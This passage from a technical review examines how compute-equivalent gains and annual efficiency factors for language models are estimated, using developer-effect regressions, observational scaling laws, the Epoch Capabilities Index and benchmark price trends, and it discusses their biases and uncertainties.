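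Mertens and colleagues ran a test on the full sample that let the slope change from one period to the next. The slope rose from 0.642 in the first period to 0.802 in the last, a difference that was not statistically significant. They correctly concluded that they had no evidence of a change, but the data also cannot rule out a large one. If the two slopes were correct, the gain would grow 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so the gain at the top of that range would be about six times the gain at the bottom.

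Other changes made less difference. The broad results held with quarters or a smooth trend in place of the three periods, and with an asymmetrical version of the log-odds curve.

### A larger gain in mathematics

On MATH Level 5, with 785 models, shared progress is 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. Over the same interval, these gains correspond to annual factors of about 4.4 and 3.5. The difference between the benchmarks is smaller than the uncertainty in the slope for MMLU-Pro alone. The two samples overlap heavily, so some of the errors probably affect both gains in the same direction, but these two numbers alone are still weak evidence that mathematics progressed faster.

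Zhang and colleagues' finding that attainable scores in mathematics kept rising is stronger evidence. In a separate fit by model size, they estimated the score that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach. That score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of their data. Part of each rise may reflect longer training, since this comparison holds the number of parameters constant but not the compute.

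In a test of additional models released up to March 2026, the improvement on MATH Level 5 came mostly at high levels of compute, with little at low levels. A single figure such as 11 may therefore be too high for small models and too low for large ones.

The gap in compute efficiency between individual models is also wider in mathematics. Mertens and colleagues compared the residuals of the major developers' models after accounting for compute, period and developer. On MMLU-Pro, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, it uses compute 186 times as efficiently. They suggest that some developers deliberately trained for mathematics, which would help their models more on this benchmark than on others.

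### Developer effects

The same conversion turns a developer effect into a multiple of compute, $10^{\nu_j/\beta}$, relative to the baseline group of small developers outside the ten. Microsoft's effect of 1.407, for example, means that a small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to match a typical Microsoft model from the same period. The ranges below come from moving each developer effect by one standard error in either direction while holding the slope fixed.

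| Developer | Compute multiple | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 50 to 76 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 47 to 78 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 14 to 36 |
| xAI | 13 | 1.5 to 118 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1.4 to 79 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.3 to 60 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 4 to 12 |
| Google | 6 | 3.5 to 11 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 to 11 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4 |

The ranking does not reliably show which developers have the best methods. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so uncertain that any of the three could be near the top or the bottom. Their compute figures are also weak, because for large proprietary models Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain.

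The two leading developers, Microsoft and Nvidia, both make small models that learn from larger ones. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi series as an example of what synthetic training text can achieve, and Nvidia produced its Minitron models by distillation. The usual compute count leaves out the larger models, so some of the 60-fold advantage comes from uncounted compute.

A developer's effect also depends on the size of the models being compared. Across the full sample, Microsoft's estimated efficiency is 26 times DeepSeek's. Based on the coefficients for the major developers, the ratio is about 20 among models with less compute and only 1.3 among those with more. The higher-compute comparison includes few models from either company, but it suggests that Microsoft's advantage is mainly in small models.

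Mertens and colleagues' regression attributes most of the rise in the highest MMLU-Pro scores to training compute, and little to shared progress or developer effects. Llama 2 70B was the best model of the first period, with a normalised score of 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 was the best of the last, with 84.6%. They estimate that training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two models. The regression attributes 2.9 units of log-odds to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the change of developer. These add up to more than the actual rise of 2.5 because GPT-4.5 has a lower residual than Llama 2 70B.

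That low residual could mean that GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently, or that the estimate of its compute is too high. If its true compute were ten times smaller, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 and most of the apparent inefficiency would disappear. Leaving out the LifeArchitect.ai figures makes DeepSeek-V3 the best late model. Compute remains the largest contributor, with 1.5 units compared with 0.7 for shared progress.

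### Why a fixed score gives 50-fold or 8,000-fold

Mertens and colleagues also applied the least-compute frontier method to the regression's data, looking for the smallest amount of compute that reached a normalised MMLU-Pro score of 15%. Because the data are the same, any disagreement between the two results must come from the method. The compute needed fell 50-fold among the major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Both reductions are much larger than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress.

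The regression equation explains the difference. Between the first and last model on a frontier, the fall in compute is

$$\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{first}}}{C_{\text{last}}} = \frac{\Delta\delta + \Delta\nu + \Delta\varepsilon - \Delta Y}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ means the last model's value minus the first's, and $Y$ is the log-odds of the score. The period effect is only one of four terms.

For the major developers, the series begins with Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6% after about $10^{23.1}$ FLOP, and ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% after $10^{21.4}$ FLOP. The period effect contributes a factor of 7.5, and moving from a Google model to an Nvidia model contributes another factor of 10. The difference in residuals multiplies the result by 0.9, and the last model's higher score divides it by 1.3, which gives a product of about 50.

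Most of the excess over 7.5 therefore comes from comparing an average developer with one of the two most efficient in the data. The frontier method is designed to select models from the most efficient developers, so a 50-fold gain does not require any single developer to have become 50 times more efficient.

With small developers included, shared progress still accounts for a factor of 7.5, so differences among developers and individual models must account for the remaining factor of about 1,100. Several hundred extra models will include some extreme ones. If the residuals follow a bell curve with the 41-fold gap found among the major developers, the best of 687 models would typically be about 90 times as efficient as the average. An inefficient first model would make the fall larger, and small developers may vary more than major ones. Mertens and colleagues don't name the models behind the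 8,000-fold figure, so readers can't check whether contamination or a wrong compute estimate contributed to it.

The regression doesn't solve another problem with the 50-fold figure. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made Minitron 4B from Nemotron-4 15B, an existing model with 15.6 billion parameters. Nvidia removed the model's least important parts and trained what remained to imitate the original. This retraining used 94 billion tokens, while the original model had trained on 8 trillion.

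The pruned model inherits most of its ability. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter version, a pruned model reached a loss of about 2.1 after 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, while a model of the same size trained from scratch was still at 4.0.

The fall in compute at the 15% threshold depends on how much of the larger model one counts:

| Compute counted for Minitron 4B | FLOP | Compared with Flan-UL2 |
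|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ | About 50 times less |
| Retraining, plus running the larger model to produce the outputs to imitate | $5.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 24 times less |
| All of the above, plus training the larger model | $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 6 times more |

The middle row assumes that running a model takes a third as many operations per token as training it. All three counts are defensible. Nvidia had already trained the larger model and could reuse it, so the first row is a fair measure of the compute needed for one more small model. The last row is closer to what a developer starting with nothing would need. Muralidharan and colleagues spread the larger model's compute across the family and report that making the 15-, 8- and 4-billion-parameter models this way took 1.8 times less compute than training all three from scratch.

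### Quality that release dates do not capture

A deeper objection concerns the slope itself. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language-modelling loss assumed that the quality of methods and data depends only on the year of publication. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that under this assumption, Anthropic could not have better methods than xAI in the same year.

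Differences between developers bias the regression mainly when they are related to how much compute or data each developer uses. They can be related because developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If developers with better methods also train on more data, the regression attributes improvements from the methods to the extra data, so the slope is too steep and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they train on less data, the slope is too shallow and the estimated rate is too high.

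Whitfill derives the size of this bias for a simplified case in which only data matters. Let $g$ be the true yearly rate of progress and $h$ the yearly growth in dataset size, both in natural logarithms. Let $v$ be the variance of log dataset size after removing its trend over time, and $c$ its covariance with the quality that the date doesn't explain. In a large sample, the regression returns

$$\hat{g} = g - (g+h)\,\frac{c}{v+c}$$

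The result is correct only if $c$ is zero. If $g$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 1, the estimate falls to 0.2 when $c$ is a quarter of $v$ and rises to 1.0 when $c$ is minus a quarter of $v$. The bias increases with $h$, so it is worse when datasets grow quickly, as they have for language models.

The sign of $c$ is hard to know. Companies with the largest datasets may also be the best at processing data, which would make $c$ positive. But $c$ could also be negative, because a company with better methods may be able to release a leading model without a huge dataset and so have less reason to collect one.

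To see how large the effect could be, Whitfill simulated scores using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

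Comparing exponents gives a rough estimate of the actual bias. Controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, put the exponent relating loss to the amount of data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from published models. The rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Dividing the yearly logarithmic growth rate by nine would reduce their annual efficiency factor from 2.7 to 1.1.

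Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho and colleagues had attributed their low value to the scale of the models in their data. But Ho, who led the 2024 study, later wrote for Epoch AI that the assumption of equal quality was clearly false and the criticism potentially devastating.

### How far developer effects help

Mertens and colleagues' developer effects partly address the objection. If one company always has better methods and always trains larger models, its developer effect absorbs the constant difference in quality. The slope then reflects comparisons among models from the same company or the same group of companies.

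This works best for the ten developers with their own effects, who account for only 122 of the 809 models. The other 687 models fall into three groups, each with a single effect and a mix of careful and careless developers. If the small developers who joined the leaderboard later were better than the early ones, or started from better base models, the regression would count the change as shared progress. We should take this possibility seriously because the estimated gain among the major developers is lower, at 2.2, and statistically uncertain.

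The regression also treats each developer's effect as constant over time, although developers improve. Suppose a company learns to prepare its data better and then trains a larger model on the improved data. If it improved faster than the average developer, the regression has no term for the extra progress and attributes some of it to compute, which makes the slope too steep and the estimated gain too small. Mertens and colleagues say that they had too few models to let developer effects change over time, and that such changes end up in the residuals.

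Distilled models push the estimate the other way. They have little recorded compute but score unusually high for it, which makes the slope shallower. If they also become more common over time, they raise the period effect. Both changes increase the CEG, and a developer effect cannot remove them when a company releases both distilled and ordinary models. The 41-fold gap between residuals is large enough for either kind of bias to matter.

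An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a related regression to Epoch AI's capability index, with compute and release date as the only explanatory variables. It gives an annual factor of 20, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. This regression has the same weakness. The paper cautions that better methods and larger training runs tended to arrive together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

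Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers could run experiments in which they assign the methods and the compute themselves, or they could look for an event that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their methods. A sudden chip shortage might qualify, but only if developers didn't respond by finding more efficient ways to train.

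## Observational scaling laws that join many benchmarks

A regression on one benchmark can use only that benchmark's scores, which are noisy and exist for only some models. Researchers can use more of the published data by fitting many benchmarks together, assuming that all the scores depend on a few underlying abilities. They call the result an observational scaling law because it uses existing models from many families rather than new training runs. The number of abilities it allows determines whether it can show different compute-equivalent gains on different benchmarks.

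### Capability in units of Llama 2 compute

The method comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Their analysis has three steps:

1. Put the scores in a table of models and benchmarks, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation. Each combination serves as a capability measure.
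2. Within each model family, fit a straight line relating each capability measure to the logarithm of training compute.
3. Across all families, fit a sigmoid relating the capability measures to the score on a target benchmark.

The first combination is roughly an overall average and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together, the three account for about 97%.

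For a model $m$ from family $f$ with training compute $C_m$, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$S_m = \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \ln\frac{s_m}{1-s_m} = \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

Here $S_m$ is the list of capability measures and $s_m$ is the score on the target benchmark. A model's family determines how quickly capabilities rise with compute ($\theta_f$) and the level they start from ($\nu_f$). Neither term appears in the second equation, so two models with the same capabilities should get the same score however much compute each used.

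Combining the equations gives a straight line for each family. If $P_m$ is the log-odds that the fit predicts for the target benchmark, then $P_m = w_f \log C_m + b_f$, where $w_f$ and $b_f$ depend on both the family and the benchmark. Any model can then be compared with a reference family by asking how much compute that family would need for the same $P_m$:

$$\log \bar{C}_{m,f} = \frac{P_m - b_f}{w_f}$$

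Ruan and colleagues chose Llama 2 as the reference. The calculation doesn't require the model's own training compute, so it works even for GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published. A CEG does require it, because the last step is to divide $\bar{C}_{m,f}$ by $C_m$. For a model from another family $g$, the result is

$$\log \text{CEG} = \frac{b_g - b_f}{w_f} + \left(\frac{w_g}{w_f} - 1\right)\log C_m$$

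The second term is zero if the two families have the same slope. Otherwise the gain changes with scale, as it did between the LSTM and the transformer.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Some of the target tasks, such as unscrambling words, had a reputation for sudden jumps in performance that couldn't be predicted from small models. The capability measures predicted the larger models' scores much better than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the formulas remained accurate for models released over the following months, including Llama 3.1-405B.

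These are good tests of the link between capabilities and scores. A CEG also depends on the link between compute and capabilities, which has weaker support. Ruan and colleagues report that straight lines explain more than 90% of the variation within families. But most open families have only three to five sizes, and a straight line through three rising points often fits that well.

The same approach can estimate the gain from a technique. Ruan and colleagues fitted one sigmoid to GSM8K scores with chain-of-thought prompting and another to scores without it, leaving GSM8K out of the capability measures. The horizontal distance between the two curves would be a CEG in units of Llama 2 compute, although they reported only the difference in scores. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so the method needs few model evaluations.

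Chain-of-thought prompting also changed the fitted weights, tying GSM8K scores more closely to general knowledge and programming ability. A new prompt can therefore change which abilities a benchmark measures, and so change the estimated gain of one model family over another.

### Separate skills with shared slopes

Estimating a slope for every family is difficult when each has only a few models. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, avoid this by giving all families the same slopes. They model each benchmark's log-odds as a weighted sum of a few skills plus a constant. Skill $k$ in family $f$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

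$$\text{skill}_{fk} = a_{fk} + \beta_{k1}\ln N + \beta_{k2}\ln D + \beta_{k3}\ln N \ln D$$

The offset $a_{fk}$ measures how efficiently the family turns compute into that skill. It works like a developer effect in a regression on one benchmark, except that each family has one offset per skill. It absorbs the effects of data quality, fine-tuning and anything else the family's models have in common. Since families share the same slopes, one model is enough to estimate a new family's offsets.

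The formula treats parameters and tokens separately, so a given increase in compute can raise a skill by different amounts depending on how developers divide it between the two. Calculating a CEG from Sloth therefore requires a rule for dividing the older family's extra compute, such as increasing parameters and tokens by the same factor. Because of the last term, the benefit of extra compute also depends on a model's size.

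Maia Polo and colleagues collected data on 30 model families and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH Level 5. They held out one family at a time and predicted the scores of its larger models. Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of a variant that also used model size and token count.

A fit can predict scores accurately and still give an inaccurate CEG, because a predicted score depends on the sum of the offset and the contribution from compute, while a CEG depends on the ratio of the offset to the slope. If the fitted slope is too steep and the offsets of families with larger models are too low, the two errors can cancel in the predicted scores but still distort the CEG.

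Many different sets of skills and weights predict exactly the same scores, and Maia Polo and colleagues choose the set that is easiest to interpret. This choice affects any claim about the gain in a particular skill, such as "reasoning", but not the CEG on a benchmark, which depends only on the predicted scores.

### When the gain is the same on every benchmark

A simplified version of these models shows when benchmarks can have different gains. Suppose that skills depend only on total compute, and that an old and a new family have the same slopes. Benchmark $j$ puts weight $\lambda_{jk}$ on skill $k$ and has difficulty $d_j$:

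$$\ln\frac{s_j}{1-s_j} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\left(a_k + \beta_k \log_{10} C\right) - d_j$$

Let $\Delta a_k$ be the new family's lead in skill $k$ at equal compute. Setting the two families' scores equal removes the difficulty and leaves

$$\log_{10}\text{CEG}_j = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,\Delta a_k}{\sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,\beta_k}$$

With only one skill, the weight $\lambda_j$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The gain is then $10^{\Delta a/\beta}$ on every benchmark, regardless of how hard the benchmark is or how steeply its scores rise. Fitting a one-skill model therefore cannot reveal differences in gains between benchmarks, because the model's equation makes them equal. Any real differences end up in the model's errors.

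If two families had different slopes but still only one capability, the gain would change with compute but would be the same on every benchmark at any given level of compute.

When models differ in several skills, the CEG depends on how much weight the test gives each skill. Suppose the new family leads by 0.6 in the first skill and 0.1 in the second, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.5 to each skill. On a test of the first skill alone, the CEG is $10^{0.6/0.5}$, or about 16. On a test of the second alone, it is $10^{0.1/0.5}$, or about 1.6. On a test that weights them equally, it is $10^{0.35/0.5}$, or about 5. The last column of the table shows how the gains change if compute raises the second skill only half as fast.

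| Weight on first skill | Weight on second skill | CEG with equal slopes | CEG with second slope halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 16 | 16 |
| 75% | 25% | 8.9 | 12 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 25% | 75% | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Halving the slope raises the gain on every test that involves the second skill, even though the new family's lead in both skills is unchanged.

Real benchmarks usually measure a mixture of skills. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes SWE-Bench Pro as most sensitive to agentic coding but still somewhat sensitive to mathematical ability. If all the weights are positive, the gain on a mixed test lies between the gains on its component skills. The components that Ruan and colleagues use can have negative weights, so the gain can fall outside that range. With weights of 1 and −0.5 and equal slopes, the example gives a CEG of about 160.

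These formulas don't settle how many skills exist, and Ruan and colleagues' three components are simply enough to summarise eight benchmarks.

If benchmark performance depended on two skills, a single fitted index would give some average of the two gains, which would depend on the choice of benchmarks. In the example, the CEG would be 10 if the benchmark pool put 80% of its weight on the first skill, and 2.5 if it put 80% on the second.

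### About six times a year on a single index

Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers took the simplest approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model one capability score. The underlying statistics resemble item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{m,b} = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right)$$

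where $\sigma$ is the standard S-shaped function. In this formula $C_m$ stands for capability instead of compute, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same tests, so the index can connect old models to new ones long after the old benchmarks have saturated.

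Compute enters only after this fit. The researchers write $C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$, where $F_m$ is training compute and $b_m$ measures the quality of a model's methods and data. They then estimate the annual efficiency factor in two steps:

1. Estimate the slope $k$ within families whose models share a training recipe, and average the results. The LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families give an average of 0.168.
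2. Use that slope to calculate $b_m$ for every model, and measure how fast it rises among the models that were the most capable at release. Leaving out distilled models, the rise is 0.297 a year.

The resulting factor is $\exp(0.297/0.168)$, or about 6 a year.

Estimating the slope within families addresses Whitfill's objection that developers with better methods may also train larger models. When the researchers instead fitted one slope to all models with known compute, it was steeper, at 0.22, as expected if the objection is correct, and the annual factor fell to 2.7. But the within-family estimate uses three families from one company, with four models in each.

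The result depends heavily on that slope. Using each family's own slope gives annual factors of 5 for LLaMA, 4 for LLaMA 2 and 20 for LLaMA 3.1. Their 95% intervals together run from 1 to 50.

Some algebra shows why the range is so wide. Let $r$ be the yearly rise in capability at the frontier and $G$ the yearly growth factor of training compute. Quality then rises by $r - k\ln G$ a year, and dividing by $k$ gives the annual factor:

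$$g = \exp\left(\frac{r - k\ln G}{k}\right) = \frac{e^{r/k}}{G}$$

A shallower slope means that more of the progress is attributed to better methods and that each unit of progress is equivalent to more compute. The paper puts $r$ at 0.55, and its central estimates then imply that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Changing only the slope, with $r$ and compute growth held fixed, closely reproduces the other estimates.

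| Source of the slope | Slope $k$ | Annual factor from the formula | Annual factor in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 4 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.7 | 5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 22 | 20 |

Nearly all the disagreement between these estimates therefore comes from how much a unit of compute improves capabilities, not how quickly capabilities rose. The researchers trust the LLaMA 3.1 slope least because it implies much faster progress than earlier studies found, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

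The choice of models makes a smaller difference. Besides the most capable models, the researchers tracked those with the highest $b_m$ at any given time, meaning the models that made the best use of their compute. For this second group, the central estimate rose from 6 to about 9 a year, with a range from 3 to 40. The group can include small, efficient models that were never the most capable, so its rate doesn't describe progress among the strongest models.

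The estimated yearly rise in frontier capability also depends on the choice of benchmarks. It varied from 0.43 to 0.64 when the researchers repeatedly dropped random subsets of them. If the slope and the growth of compute stayed the same, that range would correspond to annual factors from 2.9 to 10. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same.

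The paper also compared benchmarks for which leading developers publish scores with benchmarks for which they don't, since developers may train specifically for the first group. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the average slope, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute, so a gap too small for the test to detect could still noticeably change a CEG.

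All these conversions assume that better methods raise $b$ without changing $k$, so the curves stay parallel. The researchers acknowledge that $k$ may change too, but they had too few leading models at widely different levels of compute to test this. As a partial check, they compared models with similar compute released at different times. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year, equivalent to 11 times as much compute at the average slope, but the rise ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units depending on the level of compute.

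### Mathematics and software engineering

The index predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks where more than 40 models have scores, explaining 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, an image test, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. One developer's methods can therefore help more on code and another's on images, but an index that gives each model a single capability score treats such differences as noise.

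Epoch AI now maintains a version of this index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it combines item response theory with Bayesian modelling, which also estimates the uncertainty of each score. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using benchmarks from one domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

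The scores for September 2026 show differences that the general index hides. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports the following:

| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index and trails it by three in software engineering. If a single capability determined both scores, the same model would lead in both columns. If the two models had used equal training compute, the CEG of GPT-6 Astra relative to Claude Fable 5.1 would be above 1 on the general index and below 1 in software engineering.

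Gaps this small could be partly noise. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, a slightly older model, extends about three points on either side of its general score, and a domain index uses fewer benchmarks. The six-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two domain scores is stronger evidence of specialisation than either comparison with Claude. Newer versions have since replaced both models, and Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer versions now have the highest general scores.

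The domain indices cannot be used to estimate separate annual efficiency factors for mathematics and software engineering because, as Epoch AI warns, their construction makes every domain index rise at the same overall pace as the general one. If mathematics scores had risen especially fast, the general fit would have given mathematics benchmarks steeper curves, and the re-estimated capabilities would show no extra growth. The indices can still show that a model is unusually strong in one domain, or that a developer's models have gone from weak to strong in it.

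### From index points to compute

Epoch AI sets the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but these two numbers are arbitrary. A score of 160 therefore does not represent twice as much capability as a score of 80. Differences between scores are meaningful, but converting them to compute requires a slope, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute.

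Epoch AI lists scores for Meta's Llama families, which allow a rough estimate of that slope. Meta trained the sizes within each family on about the same amount of text, so compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Family | Rise in general index | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold compute | Compute equivalent of six points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 15.2 | 10-fold | 15.2 | 2.5-fold |
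| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | 13.6 | 51-fold | 8.0 | 5.6-fold |

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering could thus correspond to a 2.5-fold or 5.6-fold difference in compute, depending on the model family. Even this range is too narrow, because the smallest Llama 3.1 model's score has a 90% interval from 104 to 121. If the largest model's score is held fixed, moving the smallest model's score from one end of that interval to the other changes the compute equivalent of six points from 2.6-fold to 22-fold.

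The relation may not be linear either. In the Llama 3.1 family, the slope is about 11 points per tenfold increase between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only 4.6 between the 70- and 405-billion ones. The slope also falls in the Llama 2 family, although these comparisons are noisy enough that its 34-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 13-billion one. If the decline is real, each point corresponds to more compute among larger models, and a slope estimated from old, small models would understate recent gains.

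The same problem affects estimates of the overall rate of progress. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on the general index has risen by 14 points a year. That rise is equivalent to an 8-fold yearly increase in compute at the Llama 2 slope and a 56-fold increase at the Llama 3.1 slope. If actual training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as the earlier calculation implied, the annual efficiency factor would be about 2 at the Llama 2 slope and 12 at the Llama 3.1 slope.

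A conversion for one domain also needs a slope for that domain. Both Llama slopes describe the general index, and extra compute may raise mathematics scores faster or slower than coding scores. In terms of the two-skill example, the domain indices estimate a model's level in each skill, but not the slopes $\beta_k$. Estimating those slopes would require domain scores and training compute for several model sizes from one recent family.

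## What prices and pretraining loss add

Most estimates of training efficiency depend on outsiders' guesses about how much compute developers used. Prices and pretraining losses don't require such guesses. Developers publish their prices, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses. Both kinds of data are evidence about whether gains really differ between benchmarks, though neither gives a compute-equivalent gain directly.

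### The price of a fixed score

Cottier and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the price per token falls among models that reach a given score. The price fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model writes. A reasoning model that charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many costs five times more per question. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the price of running a whole benchmark. They took the lowest available token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to October 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. For each benchmark they then fitted

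$$\ln P_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $P_{it}$ is the price of running model $i$ on the benchmark at time $t$ (in years) and $s_i$ is its score. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year.

On GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The central estimate for SWE-bench Verified was similar, but it came from only 19 models, compared with 93 on GPQA Diamond, and its interval was wide enough to include no fall. These results provide no evidence that prices fell at different rates for science and mathematics, and very little evidence about software engineering.

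Gundlach and colleagues suggest three reasons why their figures are far below the top of Cottier and colleagues' range. They count all the tokens a model uses, their data start a year later and so miss the first price cuts in a new market, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

The 5- to 10-fold figure covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. This filter removes expensive late models but keeps expensive early ones, so it makes the trend steeper, much as the least-compute frontier does. With every model included, the annual fall in price was smaller by almost a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to developers who were aiming for speed or other abilities, but the filter probably accounts for some of it. Noise in the scores causes an error in the opposite direction, because it keeps the regression from fully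 correcting for the higher scores of newer models, which makes the fall in price look too small.

The rate of price decline varied much more within GPQA Diamond than between the benchmarks. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more. Models also reached the highest band most recently, so its trend covers the shortest period. In MIRI's analysis, the most extreme factors also came from the shortest periods.

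Another price study does show costs falling at very different rates on two mathematics tests. Erol and colleagues (2025) measured "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite the study as finding that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder competition.

### Separating algorithms from competition and hardware

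Prices can fall without any improvement in the models, because companies cut their margins or buy cheaper chips. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. Anyone may host an open model, so competition should push its price towards the cost of the hardware time it uses. They therefore repeated the regression with open models only, and divided the resulting rate by the rate at which hardware became cheaper:

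$$g_{\text{algorithm}} = \frac{g_{\text{open price}}}{g_{\text{hardware}}}$$

The remaining factor was about 3 per year. This estimate was not possible for SWE-bench Verified because Epoch AI had tested almost no open models on it.

The data offer some support for treating open models separately. Among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, the overall price dropped suddenly, but the price of open models did not. The drop is more likely due to competition between sellers of closed models than to a technical advance that open models missed.

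As a check, Gundlach and colleagues cite an experimental study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. Over about two years, that is only 1.8-fold a year, which is closer to the fall in price for their weakest models than to their own annual figure, despite the similar number.

### Why a price is a poor guide to training compute

The annual factor of 3 looks like Ho and colleagues' figure of 2.7 for training, but the two describe different quantities. By the usual approximations, a model with $N$ parameters uses

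$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{answer}} \approx 2NT$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $T$ the number of tokens processed to give an answer. The price of an answer depends on $N$ and $T$ but not on $D$, so a developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer.

For example, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, as does a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 17.5 trillion tokens. If both reach the same score, the smaller model's training CEG relative to the larger one is exactly 1, even though it needs almost nine times less computation per token.

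A fall in price can also understate the training gain. If developers always balance parameters and data to minimise training compute, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A method that reaches the same score with a third as many parameters then needs about a ninth of the training compute. A threefold fall in price could therefore accompany no training gain or a ninefold one.

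Reasoning models break the link altogether because they raise $T$. For example, the newer of the two Qwen models that MIRI compared was much cheaper to train than the older one but much more expensive to run. Better serving software has the opposite effect, since it lowers a model's price without any retraining.

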